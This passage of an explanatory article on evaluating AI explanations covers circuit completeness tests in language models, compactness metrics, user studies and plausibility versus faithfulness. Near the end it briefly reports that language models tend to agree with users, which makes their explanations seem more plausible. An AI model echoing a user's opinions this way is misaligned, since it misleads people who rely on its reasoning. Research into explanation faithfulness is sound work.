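| Fidelity, if we predict approval whenever the rule doesn't apply | 14 refusals and 59 approvals out of 100 | 73% |

The 73% is less impressive than it looks, because a surrogate that approved everybody would score 60%.

Some researchers compare the surrogate's accuracy with the model's instead. Nauta and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether the two make the same mistakes. The two could each be right in 90% of cases but agree in only 80%. Nauta and colleagues also warn against treating fidelity as evidence of how a model reasons, because for any classifier, one can construct another with identical outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

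### Internal reasoning

Our lender's formula is fully reasoning-complete, because the formula is the model. A surrogate trained only to copy the model's outputs is at the other extreme. Most evaluators judge reasoning-completeness qualitatively, since calculating the share of the model's reasoning that an explanation captures requires knowing the true reasoning.

Nauta and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the problem. An evaluator can apply the explanation method to a transparent model as if its workings were unknown, then compare the explanation with the model's actual formula. Or the evaluator can create artificial data that should lead the model to reason in a known way, such as pictures of flowers that differ between classes only in colour. The second approach fails if the model learned to reason differently, so the researchers recommend at least reporting whether the model performs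 the task accurately.

Neither option is available for a language model already trained on ordinary text. Researchers who study circuits try to measure completeness in such a model by intervening inside the network.

### Wang and colleagues' tests for circuits

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that lets GPT-2 Small finish sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is Ann. They measured performance by *F*, the average gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. To test a circuit on its own, they replaced the outputs of all components outside it with averages that carry no information about which name is right.

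The full model had a gap of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, reproducing 87% of the performance. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness. But a faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses or has as backups. They had already found that knocking out all the "name movers", the components that copy the right name into the answer, shrank the gap by only 5% because backup components took over.

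Their completeness test damages the circuit and the full model in the same way and compares the results:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|,

where *M* is the model, *C* the circuit, *K* a set of components from the circuit, and "\" means "with these knocked out". The circuit is complete if this number is small for every possible *K*.

In the example of the lender with the either-or penalty, the test can catch an explanation that names only missed payments. Removing missed payments from both the explanation and the model leaves the explanation with no reason for the penalty, but the model still applies it, which shows that the explanation omitted another reason.

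Wang and colleagues also wanted to rule out unnecessary components. For each component *v*, they looked for a set *K* that makes the following number large:

minimality of *v* = |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|.

The set *K* is necessary because some components act as backups for others. Removing one of two redundant components changes nothing until the other is removed too. Every component in the circuit passed the test, though removing some of them changed performance by only about 1% of the original gap.

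Completeness was harder to establish. The number of possible sets doubles with each added component, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random sets and whole functional groups gave small incompleteness scores. A search that added components to *K* one at a time to maximize the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. Most of the sets it found mixed components from several groups, and nobody could identify what the circuit was missing.

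They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup components. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so it looked more faithful than the main circuit, but even random knockouts showed that it was incomplete. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would have preferred this smaller circuit, even though it left out more.

### Newer circuit tests

Many researchers now use a test that needs less computation, in which they remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how badly the model then performs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test because a small sample of sets can give unreliable results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a circuit of only 11 neurons that kept 95% of the full model's probability for the word under study. Removing a complete circuit would leave none of that probability, but removing these neurons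 left 20%, so other parts of the network could still produce the word.

The removal test is Wang and colleagues' test with *K* set to the entire circuit. If *K* is empty, their test becomes the faithfulness test. A circuit can pass the removal test and fail the faithfulness test, or the reverse.

Chen and colleagues explain when this happens by treating connections in a network as logic gates. An AND gate works only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate works if any of them is, and an adder sums its inputs. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input to the AND gates and adders but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs every input to the OR gates and adders but only one input to each AND gate, because losing one input is enough to disable an AND gate.

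Common search methods corrupt parts of a normal run and keep the parts whose corruption damages the output. They tend to miss OR gates, since corrupting one backup has no effect while another still works. Chen and colleagues therefore add the reverse experiment, which starts from a corrupted run and restores parts of it. Connections that matter only in the first experiment belong to AND gates, those that matter only in the second belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both belong to adders.

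Terminology varies here as well. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes a "completeness test" that replaces everything outside the explanation with baseline values and checks whether the behaviour persists. Wang and colleagues would call the property being tested faithfulness.

### Benchmarks and attribution graphs

Benchmarks for circuits concentrate on how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour at different sizes. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, defines the share of behaviour that a circuit recovers as

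*f* = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

where *m* is the gap between the scores of the right answer and an alternative, *N* the full network and ∅ the network with every component knocked out. The benchmark calculates *f* for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections and plots the results as a curve. One score is the area under the curve. It rewards methods that find components that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, where zero is best. That score also takes account of components that make the model worse at the task.

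On the task that Wang and colleagues studied, random circuits in GPT-2 Small had a distance of 0.75 from the full model, and those found by the best method had a distance of 0.02. On difficult school science questions with the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the distances were 0.74 and 0.18.

Neither area penalises a method for missing backups. A method that keeps only one of two redundant paths can reach *f* = 1 with a smaller circuit, so it may score better than a method that finds both. *MIB* partly compensates by including a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. On this test, the best method scored 0.81 out of 1 and random ranking scored 0.44. Exact activation patching, which swaps in each component's activity from a different input and measures the effect, scored 0.28, although it had the best distance on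 GPT-2 Small, 0.02. These two results come from different models, but they are a good reason not to assume that a circuit contains the right connections because it reproduces the behaviour.

More recent work has the same emphasis. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used *MIB*'s curves. In that competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and using circuits in language models, describes evaluation as checking whether a circuit is faithful, stable and robust, but does not list completeness.

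Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs, which partially reveal the steps that led a model to a particular output. To make a graph, researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in made of more interpretable features. "Error nodes" represent whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce. The graph's completeness score is the share of its nodes' inputs that come from features or the prompt rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only the paths from prompt to output that avoid error nodes.

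Two kinds of stand-in can have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. For one prompt, Anthropic's researchers compared two that scored 0.80 and 0.78 on completeness but 0.61 and 0.37 on replacement. Shortening a graph can also make it less complete. Cutting one from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58.

A high score means the errors play a small part in the graph. It doesn't show that the original model works the same way as the stand-in, so researchers have to test that separately by changing features inside the original model and checking the effects.

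### What readers learn from fuller explanations

All these tests compare an explanation with a model. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied how completeness affects readers. They gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each. The system found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose the songs. Participants received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it.

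The researchers varied soundness, their word for faithfulness, by explaining the actual 100 trees, a single tree trained to imitate them, or a tree with only one feature. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners. The medium and high completeness levels also included the system's certainty, and the high level added a flow chart of the whole process. Each participant saw one of four combinations. The researchers scored participants' mental models, their understanding of how the system worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and scaling the result to 0–10.

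| Soundness | Completeness | Results |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best mental-model scores, and mostly high trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest mental-model scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst mental models, and explanations that seemed less worth the effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average mental model and the best ratio of benefit to effort, but the three lowest trust ratings |

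Kulesza and colleagues found that participants in the two high-completeness groups named more of the features that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). This contradicted the researchers' expectation that the fullest explanations would overwhelm people and the medium ones would be the best compromise. High soundness alone did not improve participants' answers in this way. Participants who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others.

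With four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The study also can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of the kind. Only two participants mentioned the certainty figures, while those who consulted the flow chart were more likely to describe the process correctly than those who used any other sheet, so one good diagram may explain much of the benefit. The fuller explanations also had an advantage because the score rewarded knowledge of the system and they contained more of the answers.

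If users find a full explanation too much effort, Kulesza and colleagues suggest reducing soundness and preserving completeness. That may be acceptable for a music app, but our lender couldn't do this because its notice has to give the true reasons.

### Who decides what completeness requires

One view is that completeness is a technical matter once somebody has chosen the model, the behaviour, the reference and the examples. A program can then calculate the 82%, run the deletion check or score the circuit without anyone's opinion changing the result.

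This is correct, but those choices strongly affect the result. *MIB* acknowledges that the alternative input largely defines the task. If researchers replace a name in a sentence with a random one, they are studying how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it produces the right name. The examples matter too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found in GPT-2 using sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit was already poor, but the drop supports Zhao's point that an explanation of a mechanism is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples.

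The opposing view is that only the user's question can determine the target. Our applicant might ask three different questions. "Why did you decline me rather than approve me?" has a short answer, since missed payments alone pass both checks. "Where did I lose 22 points?" needs the whole table. "Would you treat my sister the same way?" needs an explanation that covers other applicants, so the table is little help.

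Completeness can be measured without asking what each reader wants to know. A regulator can decide what a notice must cover without consulting each applicant, and a researcher can choose a behaviour because it is convenient to study. Either choice allows a definite score that others can reproduce, but the score isn't evidence that the explanation is complete enough for somebody with a different question.

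Even with the right target, a complete explanation may not leave the reader fully informed. Kulesza and colleagues' participants all had a full list of the information the music system used, yet each of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. A program could have confirmed that the list was complete, but the researchers discovered the misunderstanding only by talking to the participants.

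## Measuring compactness

Adding detail to an explanation usually makes it more complete, but it also gives the reader more to work through. Liao and colleagues define a compact explanation as one that gives only necessary information and does not overwhelm. Most metrics measure only the amount of information, not whether it is necessary.

### Counting the parts

The simplest metric is size. Nauta and colleagues list several ways to measure it, including the number of features in an attribution, the number of rules in a set and the average number of steps from the top of a decision tree to an answer. Our lender's table has a size of 6, and the two-reason notice 2.

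Sparsity expresses size relative to the whole input:

sparsity = 1 − *k*/*n*,

where *k* is the number of features in the explanation and *n* the number available. The notice's sparsity is 67%. A relative measure allows comparisons between models of different sizes, but it can flatter a long explanation. Highlighting 50 words in a 1,000-word document gives a sparsity of 95%, and the reader still has 50 words to make sense of.

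Redundancy measures how much the parts of an explanation overlap. For two rules that apply to the groups of people *A* and *B*, a simple version is

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of people under both rules divided by the number under at least one. Our earlier rule about missed payments and high debt applied to 15 applicants out of 100. If a second rule applies to 20 applicants, 12 of whom the earlier rule already covered, the overlap is 12/23, or 52%. The second rule adds only eight people.

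### Entropy and the Gini index

A count treats a reason worth 12 points the same as a reason worth 1. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead measure how evenly an attribution spreads its contributions. They ignore the signs and convert each contribution *a*ᵢ into a share of the total,

*p*ᵢ = |*a*ᵢ| / (|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ|),

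then calculate the entropy of the shares:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ).

Entropy is zero if one feature has all the credit and highest if all features share it equally. The shares in our lender's table are 12/26, 6/26, 3/26, 2/26, 2/26 and 1/26, which gives 2.11 bits with logarithms to base 2. (Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they would report 1.46.) Six equal contributions would give 2.58 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally important features, which is easier to interpret. The table is equivalent to about 4.3 features, and the two-reason notice, with an entropy of 0.92 bits, is equivalent to 1.9.

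The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, runs the other way, so a higher value means a more concentrated explanation. With the contributions sorted from smallest to largest, ignoring signs,

*G* = 2(1|*a*₁| + 2|*a*₂| + … + *n*|*a*ₙ|) / (*n* × total) − (*n* + 1)/*n*.

The table has a Gini index of 0.44. The notice's index is 0.72 if we count the four omitted features as zeros, but 0.17 if we use only the two listed features. Entropy is the same either way. Anyone who reports a Gini index for a shortened explanation should therefore say whether it includes the omitted features.

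Entropy can be a poor measure of how much the reader has to take in. Suppose an attribution gives one feature 90% of the credit and divides the rest equally among 100 others. Its entropy is 1.13 bits, lower than the 1.58 bits of an attribution with three equal features, although it lists 101 features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. Nauta and colleagues treat entropy as a measure of how noisy an explanation is and how easy it is to memorise, not of how compact it is.

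Averaging two explanations that disagree can produce one that is less compact than either. If one method gives all the weight to missed payments and the other gives it all to the debt ratio, each explanation has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two features. Bhatt and colleagues propose searching for a blend that is no more complex than any of the originals. One of their methods moves each explanation towards the average, one feature at a time, and stops when the entropy no longer falls. This search doesn't check the blend against the model, so an evaluator would have to test its faithfulness again.

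### Chunks and description length

Psychologists describe the load on memory in chunks, units that a person can handle as one item. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A metric based on chunks adds up the ideas in each part of the explanation:

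*C* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ,

where *c*ᵢ is the number of chunks in part *i*. Liao and colleagues cite work by Abdul and colleagues from 2020 as an example of a metric built on such units. The difficulty is that the count depends on the reader. For a loan officer, "missed payments" and "debt ratio" are two chunks. An applicant who has never met the second term may need three chunks for it alone: the debts, the income and the division of one by the other.

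Description length avoids the reader by counting the bits needed to write an explanation down. It is useful for features extracted from neural networks, where a tool called a sparse autoencoder represents the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The usual measure of simplicity is the number of features active at once. But picking a feature out of a larger dictionary takes more information. If *k* features are active, the dictionary has *N* entries and each feature's strength takes *b* bits, then

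*L* = *k* (log₂ *N* + *b*).

Describing 50 active features from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 50 × (14 + 8) = 1,100 bits, with 14 bits to identify each feature and 8 to record its strength. With a dictionary of 1,048,576 more specialised features, an explanation might need only 40 at a time, but identifying each one takes 20 bits, so the description takes 40 × (20 + 8) = 1,120 bits. The second explanation is 20% shorter by the number of active features but slightly longer by description length, and that length doesn't include explaining what the extra million entries mean.

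### What a shorter notice leaves out

The table below adds our lender's reasons one at a time, from the largest harmful contribution to the one favourable feature. The two percentages are the completeness measures from the previous section, and the first can exceed 100%. The Gini index counts omitted features as zeros.

| Features listed | Share of the net gap | Share of total movement | Entropy (bits) | Gini index |
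|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 46% | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 82% | 69% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 95% | 81% | 1.38 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 105% | 88% | 1.69 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 109% | 92% | 1.86 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 2.11 | 0.44 |

The second reason adds 27 percentage points of the net gap and the third adds 14. Stopping at two or three reasons seems sensible, but we can't tell which is better from these numbers.

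One way to choose how many features to list is to fix the acceptable error beforehand. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes a metric by Nguyen and Martínez called effective complexity, the smallest number of important features that keeps the expected error within a given tolerance. We can adapt it to a single applicant by keeping only the listed features, as in the preservation check, and measuring how far the score moves. Missed payments alone leave an error of 10 points, the top two features 4 points and the top three 1 point, so the effective complexity is 1, 2 or 3, depending on which of these errors we tolerate. Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, but this method makes the choice explicit.

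### Whether shorter means easier

These metrics are based on the premise, described in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), that sparser attributions are more informative because they reduce cognitive load. Lage and colleagues tested a version of this premise by timing people as they used explanations of different kinds and lengths.

The explanations were sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, a subject chosen because nobody could have prior knowledge of it. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter it. Each of the six experiments varied one kind of complexity in one domain, either food or medicine. To vary size, the researchers used rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. Other experiments varied the number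 of new concepts from 1 to 5, or the number of times the rules repeated conditions from 2 to 5.

| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts clearly slowed people down in both domains. Length had a statistically significant effect in only one domain, and repetition in neither. By these estimates, a new concept adds as much time for a reader as five or six extra lines.

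Contrary to their expectations, Lage and colleagues found that participants were faster when concepts stayed unnamed inside longer lines than when each concept was named and defined separately. The difference was 13 seconds with the medicine rules and 8 seconds with the food rules. The separate definitions added lines, but each line took only about a second, which explains only part of the difference.

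None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, but complexity may still cause mistakes. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they timed only correct answers. They also kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed a set of practice questions. This excluded most people who struggle with rules of this kind and who might have made more mistakes with the longer ones.

The best length for an explanation also depends on whether people read it or hear it. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) reports an experiment on how well people detected a question-answering system's errors, with 75 workers in each condition. Longer explanations worked better than concise ones on a screen. They worked worse when read aloud, and were no longer significantly better than stating the system's confidence. Condensed summaries of the longer explanations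 would score better on word count, but they didn't help listeners either, apparently because they packed more information into each sentence.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined decisions rather than reading time. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weight the model gave each feature (the "clear" versions), and the other half saw a black box. With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

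The first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, measured simulatability, or how well people could predict the model's output. People with the clear two-feature model predicted it best and people with the clear eight-feature model predicted it worst, so the shorter explanation was much better by this measure.

The clear two-feature model didn't lead to better decisions than the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments the models were more accurate than the participants, so participants would have done well to follow them. But people with the clear model followed it no more closely than people with the black box (*p* = 0.5).

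The last apartment tested how people respond when the model is badly wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the wrong price than people who couldn't (*p* = 0.003), although the weight responsible for the error was on their screens. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. This comparison pools the two-feature and eight-feature versions, so we can't tell from it whether the shorter one made people less likely to follow the wrong price.

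Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those with clear models corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear models essentially disappeared. The note made the display longer, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain why people had been overloaded.

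### The length of written reasoning

The length of an explanation matters to ordinary users of language models, because a model can justify the same answer in one sentence or several pages. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared explanations of three lengths. Longer ones made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the extra text was harmful for users deciding whether to rely on an answer.

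Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and many companies show users only a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares traces with summaries. High-school graduates saw eight difficult science and maths problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and judged which answers were correct. Each condition had 25 participants, who earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

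| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants rated the summaries helpful more often than the full traces, but judged slightly fewer answers correctly with them (56.2% against 60.4%). With about 200 judgments per condition, that gap is about eight judgments and could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate length, because a different model wrote the summaries and changed the wording. Changing the content gave the most promising result, as participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. A metric that rewards brevity would have scored those explanations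 higher without the arguments against.

Shortening a chain of reasoning can also remove a step that matters, and readers may not notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took reasoning about moral scenarios, introduced omissions, contradictions and invented details, and showed it to 800 participants. Participants often trusted flawed reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion. Readers' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a shortened explanation kept everything necessary.

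### What counts as necessary

Liao and colleagues accept that a program can count units of information, but they say that capturing what is necessary may take a definition specific to the task, or the judgments of users. The loan example shows why. Suppose again that one of our applicant's three missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name, and compare two ways of giving the main reason:

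- "You missed three payments."
- "You missed three payments: a credit card in March, a phone bill in June and a car loan in October."

Every metric in this section scores the shorter sentence higher or scores the two the same. But an applicant who has never owned a car needs the longer sentence to discover the mistake, while the extra details are clutter for one who remembers all three payments. Which sentence is better depends on the reader, so it can't be calculated from the text alone. The evaluator has to know what the reader already knows and is trying to do.

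This is one reason Liao and colleagues suggest that comprehensibility could be a more informative criterion than compactness. Compactness mostly concerns mental workload, and a light workload doesn't guarantee understanding. In the film example they used to train participants, an explanation based on similar films could be more intuitive than one based on features without being any shorter. Researchers can also test comprehensibility more directly, by measuring whether people understand the explanation correctly and how quickly.

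The drawback of testing understanding is that it requires human participants, which counting features doesn't. Size is still a useful constraint, for instance when a form has room for only four reasons, but it is a poor target because a developer can always improve it by deleting something. I would fix a maximum length first and then choose the version within that limit that readers understand best.

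### A court decides how much is enough

Courts sometimes have to draw this line for real explanations, as the European Union's Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

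A credit agency gave a woman a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. This explanation was extremely compact, but an Austrian court found it insufficient because it didn't let her understand how the agency had reached the score. The explanation also seemed to be wrong, because the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

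An expert appointed by a court in Vienna went to the other extreme and wanted the agency to disclose, at a minimum, the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

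The Court of Justice held that an explanation of an automated decision must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the law with a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. But a complicated system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the right to an explanation, which is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

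The judgment doesn't specify how many reasons or words an explanation should have. It suggests that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If our lender were in the EU, one such statement would be "with no missed payments, you would have scored 60 and got the loan". But a lender that said only this would be taking a risk, because the applicant also has to understand which data the lender used, and five other features went into the score.

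Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal either. A company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The Court also distinguished the explanation from the data behind it. People have a separate right to see the personal data a company holds about them, so they can check its accuracy. An applicant in the EU could use that right to get the dates and creditors of the three missed payments, so the explanation could be shorter.

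## Measuring plausibility

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to a person, given what they already believe. An explanation is of little use to someone who finds it absurd, even if it is short and complete. Evaluators measure plausibility by comparing the explanation with reasons that people marked beforehand, or by asking people to rate the explanation.

Plausibility is a popular criterion. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) report that 68 of the 181 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that used a quantitative evaluation measured it. They argue that researchers should stop judging explanation methods by it.

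### Overlap with people's reasons

An automatic comparison needs examples that come with human reasons. *ERASER* (2019) provides seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar benchmark for hate speech, HateXplain, whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their decisions. For images, the human reason is often an outline, such as one a doctor draws around a tumour.

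If *E* is the set of features in the explanation and *H* the set that a person marked, the usual metrics are

precision = |*E* ∩ *H*| / |*E*|,

recall = |*E* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

overlap = |*E* ∩ *H*| / |*E* ∪ *H*|.

Precision falls when the explanation includes features the person didn't mark, and recall falls when it omits features the person marked. F1 and overlap each combine both errors into one number.

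Suppose our lender's explanation lists missed payments, debt ratio and income as the three largest contributions. Two loan officers read the applicant's file and mark the reasons they would give for declining. One marks the same three features, and the other marks only missed payments and income.

| Compared with | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer who marked all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
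| The colleague who marked two | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Both rows use the same model and explanation. The explanation names exactly the features the first officer marked, so the two officers also agree only to an F1 of 0.8, and no explanation could match both perfectly. Three features picked at random would average an F1 of 0.4 against the second officer. Evaluators should report both the chance score and the agreement between officers, because they make a score of 0.8 much easier to interpret.

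These metrics treat a feature as either in or out, so somebody has to decide where to cut the list. Other metrics use the contributions themselves. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) mainly uses Importance Mass, the share of the total contribution that falls on the features people marked. For our table, this is 21/26 (81%) with the first officer's reasons and 15/26 (58%) with the colleague's. The paper also uses AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen marked feature ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. With the colleague's reasons, the marked feature ranks higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the score is 0.88. The area under the precision–recall curve, which *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists among the common metrics, also covers many cut-offs at once.

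A better formula doesn't help if the human reasons are only one person's opinion. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that comparing against a single reference counts every other valid explanation as a mistake. In hate speech detection, for example, annotators with different backgrounds and values may label the same post differently, for different reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that two language models may also give different but equally valid explanations for the same prompt.

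Collecting reasons from several people helps, but the evaluator then has to combine the scores. In the loan example, the best overlap with either officer is 1 and the average is 0.83. The best overlap is the right score for testing whether a competent officer would give these reasons. The average shows how close the explanation comes to typical opinion, but it also penalises the explanation when the officers disagree with each other.

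Overlap also doesn't measure how the reasons fit together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) discusses a fact-checking example in which the important words include "Rodney" and "California". Highlighting these words separately doesn't show that the "Rodney" in the claim corresponds to the "Rodney" in the evidence. An explanation that linked the words wrongly would get the same overlap score as one that linked them correctly.

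### Ratings

Ratings work for any form of explanation, including prose that can't easily be divided into features. Jin and colleagues reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons, who each classified the brain tumours in 25 scans as high or low grade. The surgeons first judged each scan without AI help, then saw an AI's opinion with a heat map of the important regions. They made a final decision and scored from 0 to 10 how well the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. The average score was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed.

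Jin and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept an AI's suggestion, and the association remained when they adjusted for how easy each scan was. But some of the association may arise because surgeons who already think the AI has the wrong grade rate its heat map lower. Many of the surgeons who agreed with the AI may also have reached the same grade before they saw its opinion.

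Plausibility ratings also depend on the rater's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a lay reader may find convincing while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) likewise treats plausibility as dependent on the user's knowledge and biases. A plausibility rating therefore needs a description of the raters.

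Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, and Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the models' explanations seem so plausible. A rater who has revealed an opinion to the model may give an explanation a high score because it repeats that opinion.

Some evaluators use satisfaction questionnaires, which ask more broadly how people feel about an explanation, or have another language model supply the ratings.

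### Why people can't rate faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of how plausibility differs from faithfulness. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For instance, developers can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, then use it to justify a model's decisions. Its output will probably sound human, but nothing in its training ties it to the model's actual reasons.

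Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases where the reader can't tell whether a plausible explanation is faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge would rely on reasons the model never used.

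Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's judgments of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Human-marked reasons are also unsuitable for these tests, since they record what a model ought to do rather than what it does.

An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would always misrepresent the model's reasoning.

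Real methods can also look convincing for the wrong reasons. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) mentions edge detectors, which trace the outlines of objects in a picture without using the classifier. Someone who sees an outlined bird next to the label "bird" may take the outline for the classifier's reason. Nauta and colleagues cite this as an example of confirmation bias and warn that visual inspection can't tell plausible explanations from correct ones.

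### True explanations of flawed models

An accurate explanation of a flawed model can look wrong. As Palikhe and colleagues note, an explanation that seems unreasonable may reflect a problem with the model or with the explanation method, so we can't tell from a low plausibility score which one is the cause.

Suppose, for example, that the lender's model also deducted 15 points from anyone who applied after midnight, as our applicant did. The true top three reasons would be the time of the application, missed payments and the debt ratio. Their overlap with the first officer's reasons is 2/4, or 0.5. An explanation that left out the time and listed the original three features would have an overlap of 1, so an evaluator who chose by overlap would pick it even though it leaves out a fault in the model.

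A deletion test settles the question. If we change the application time to noon and the score rises by 15 points, the explanation was right and the lender should fix the model. If the score doesn't move, the explanation was wrong. Plausibility scores are much easier to interpret next to a faithfulness test:

| | Passes the faithfulness test | Fails the faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The model uses reasons that people recognise | The explanation may be hiding how the model works |
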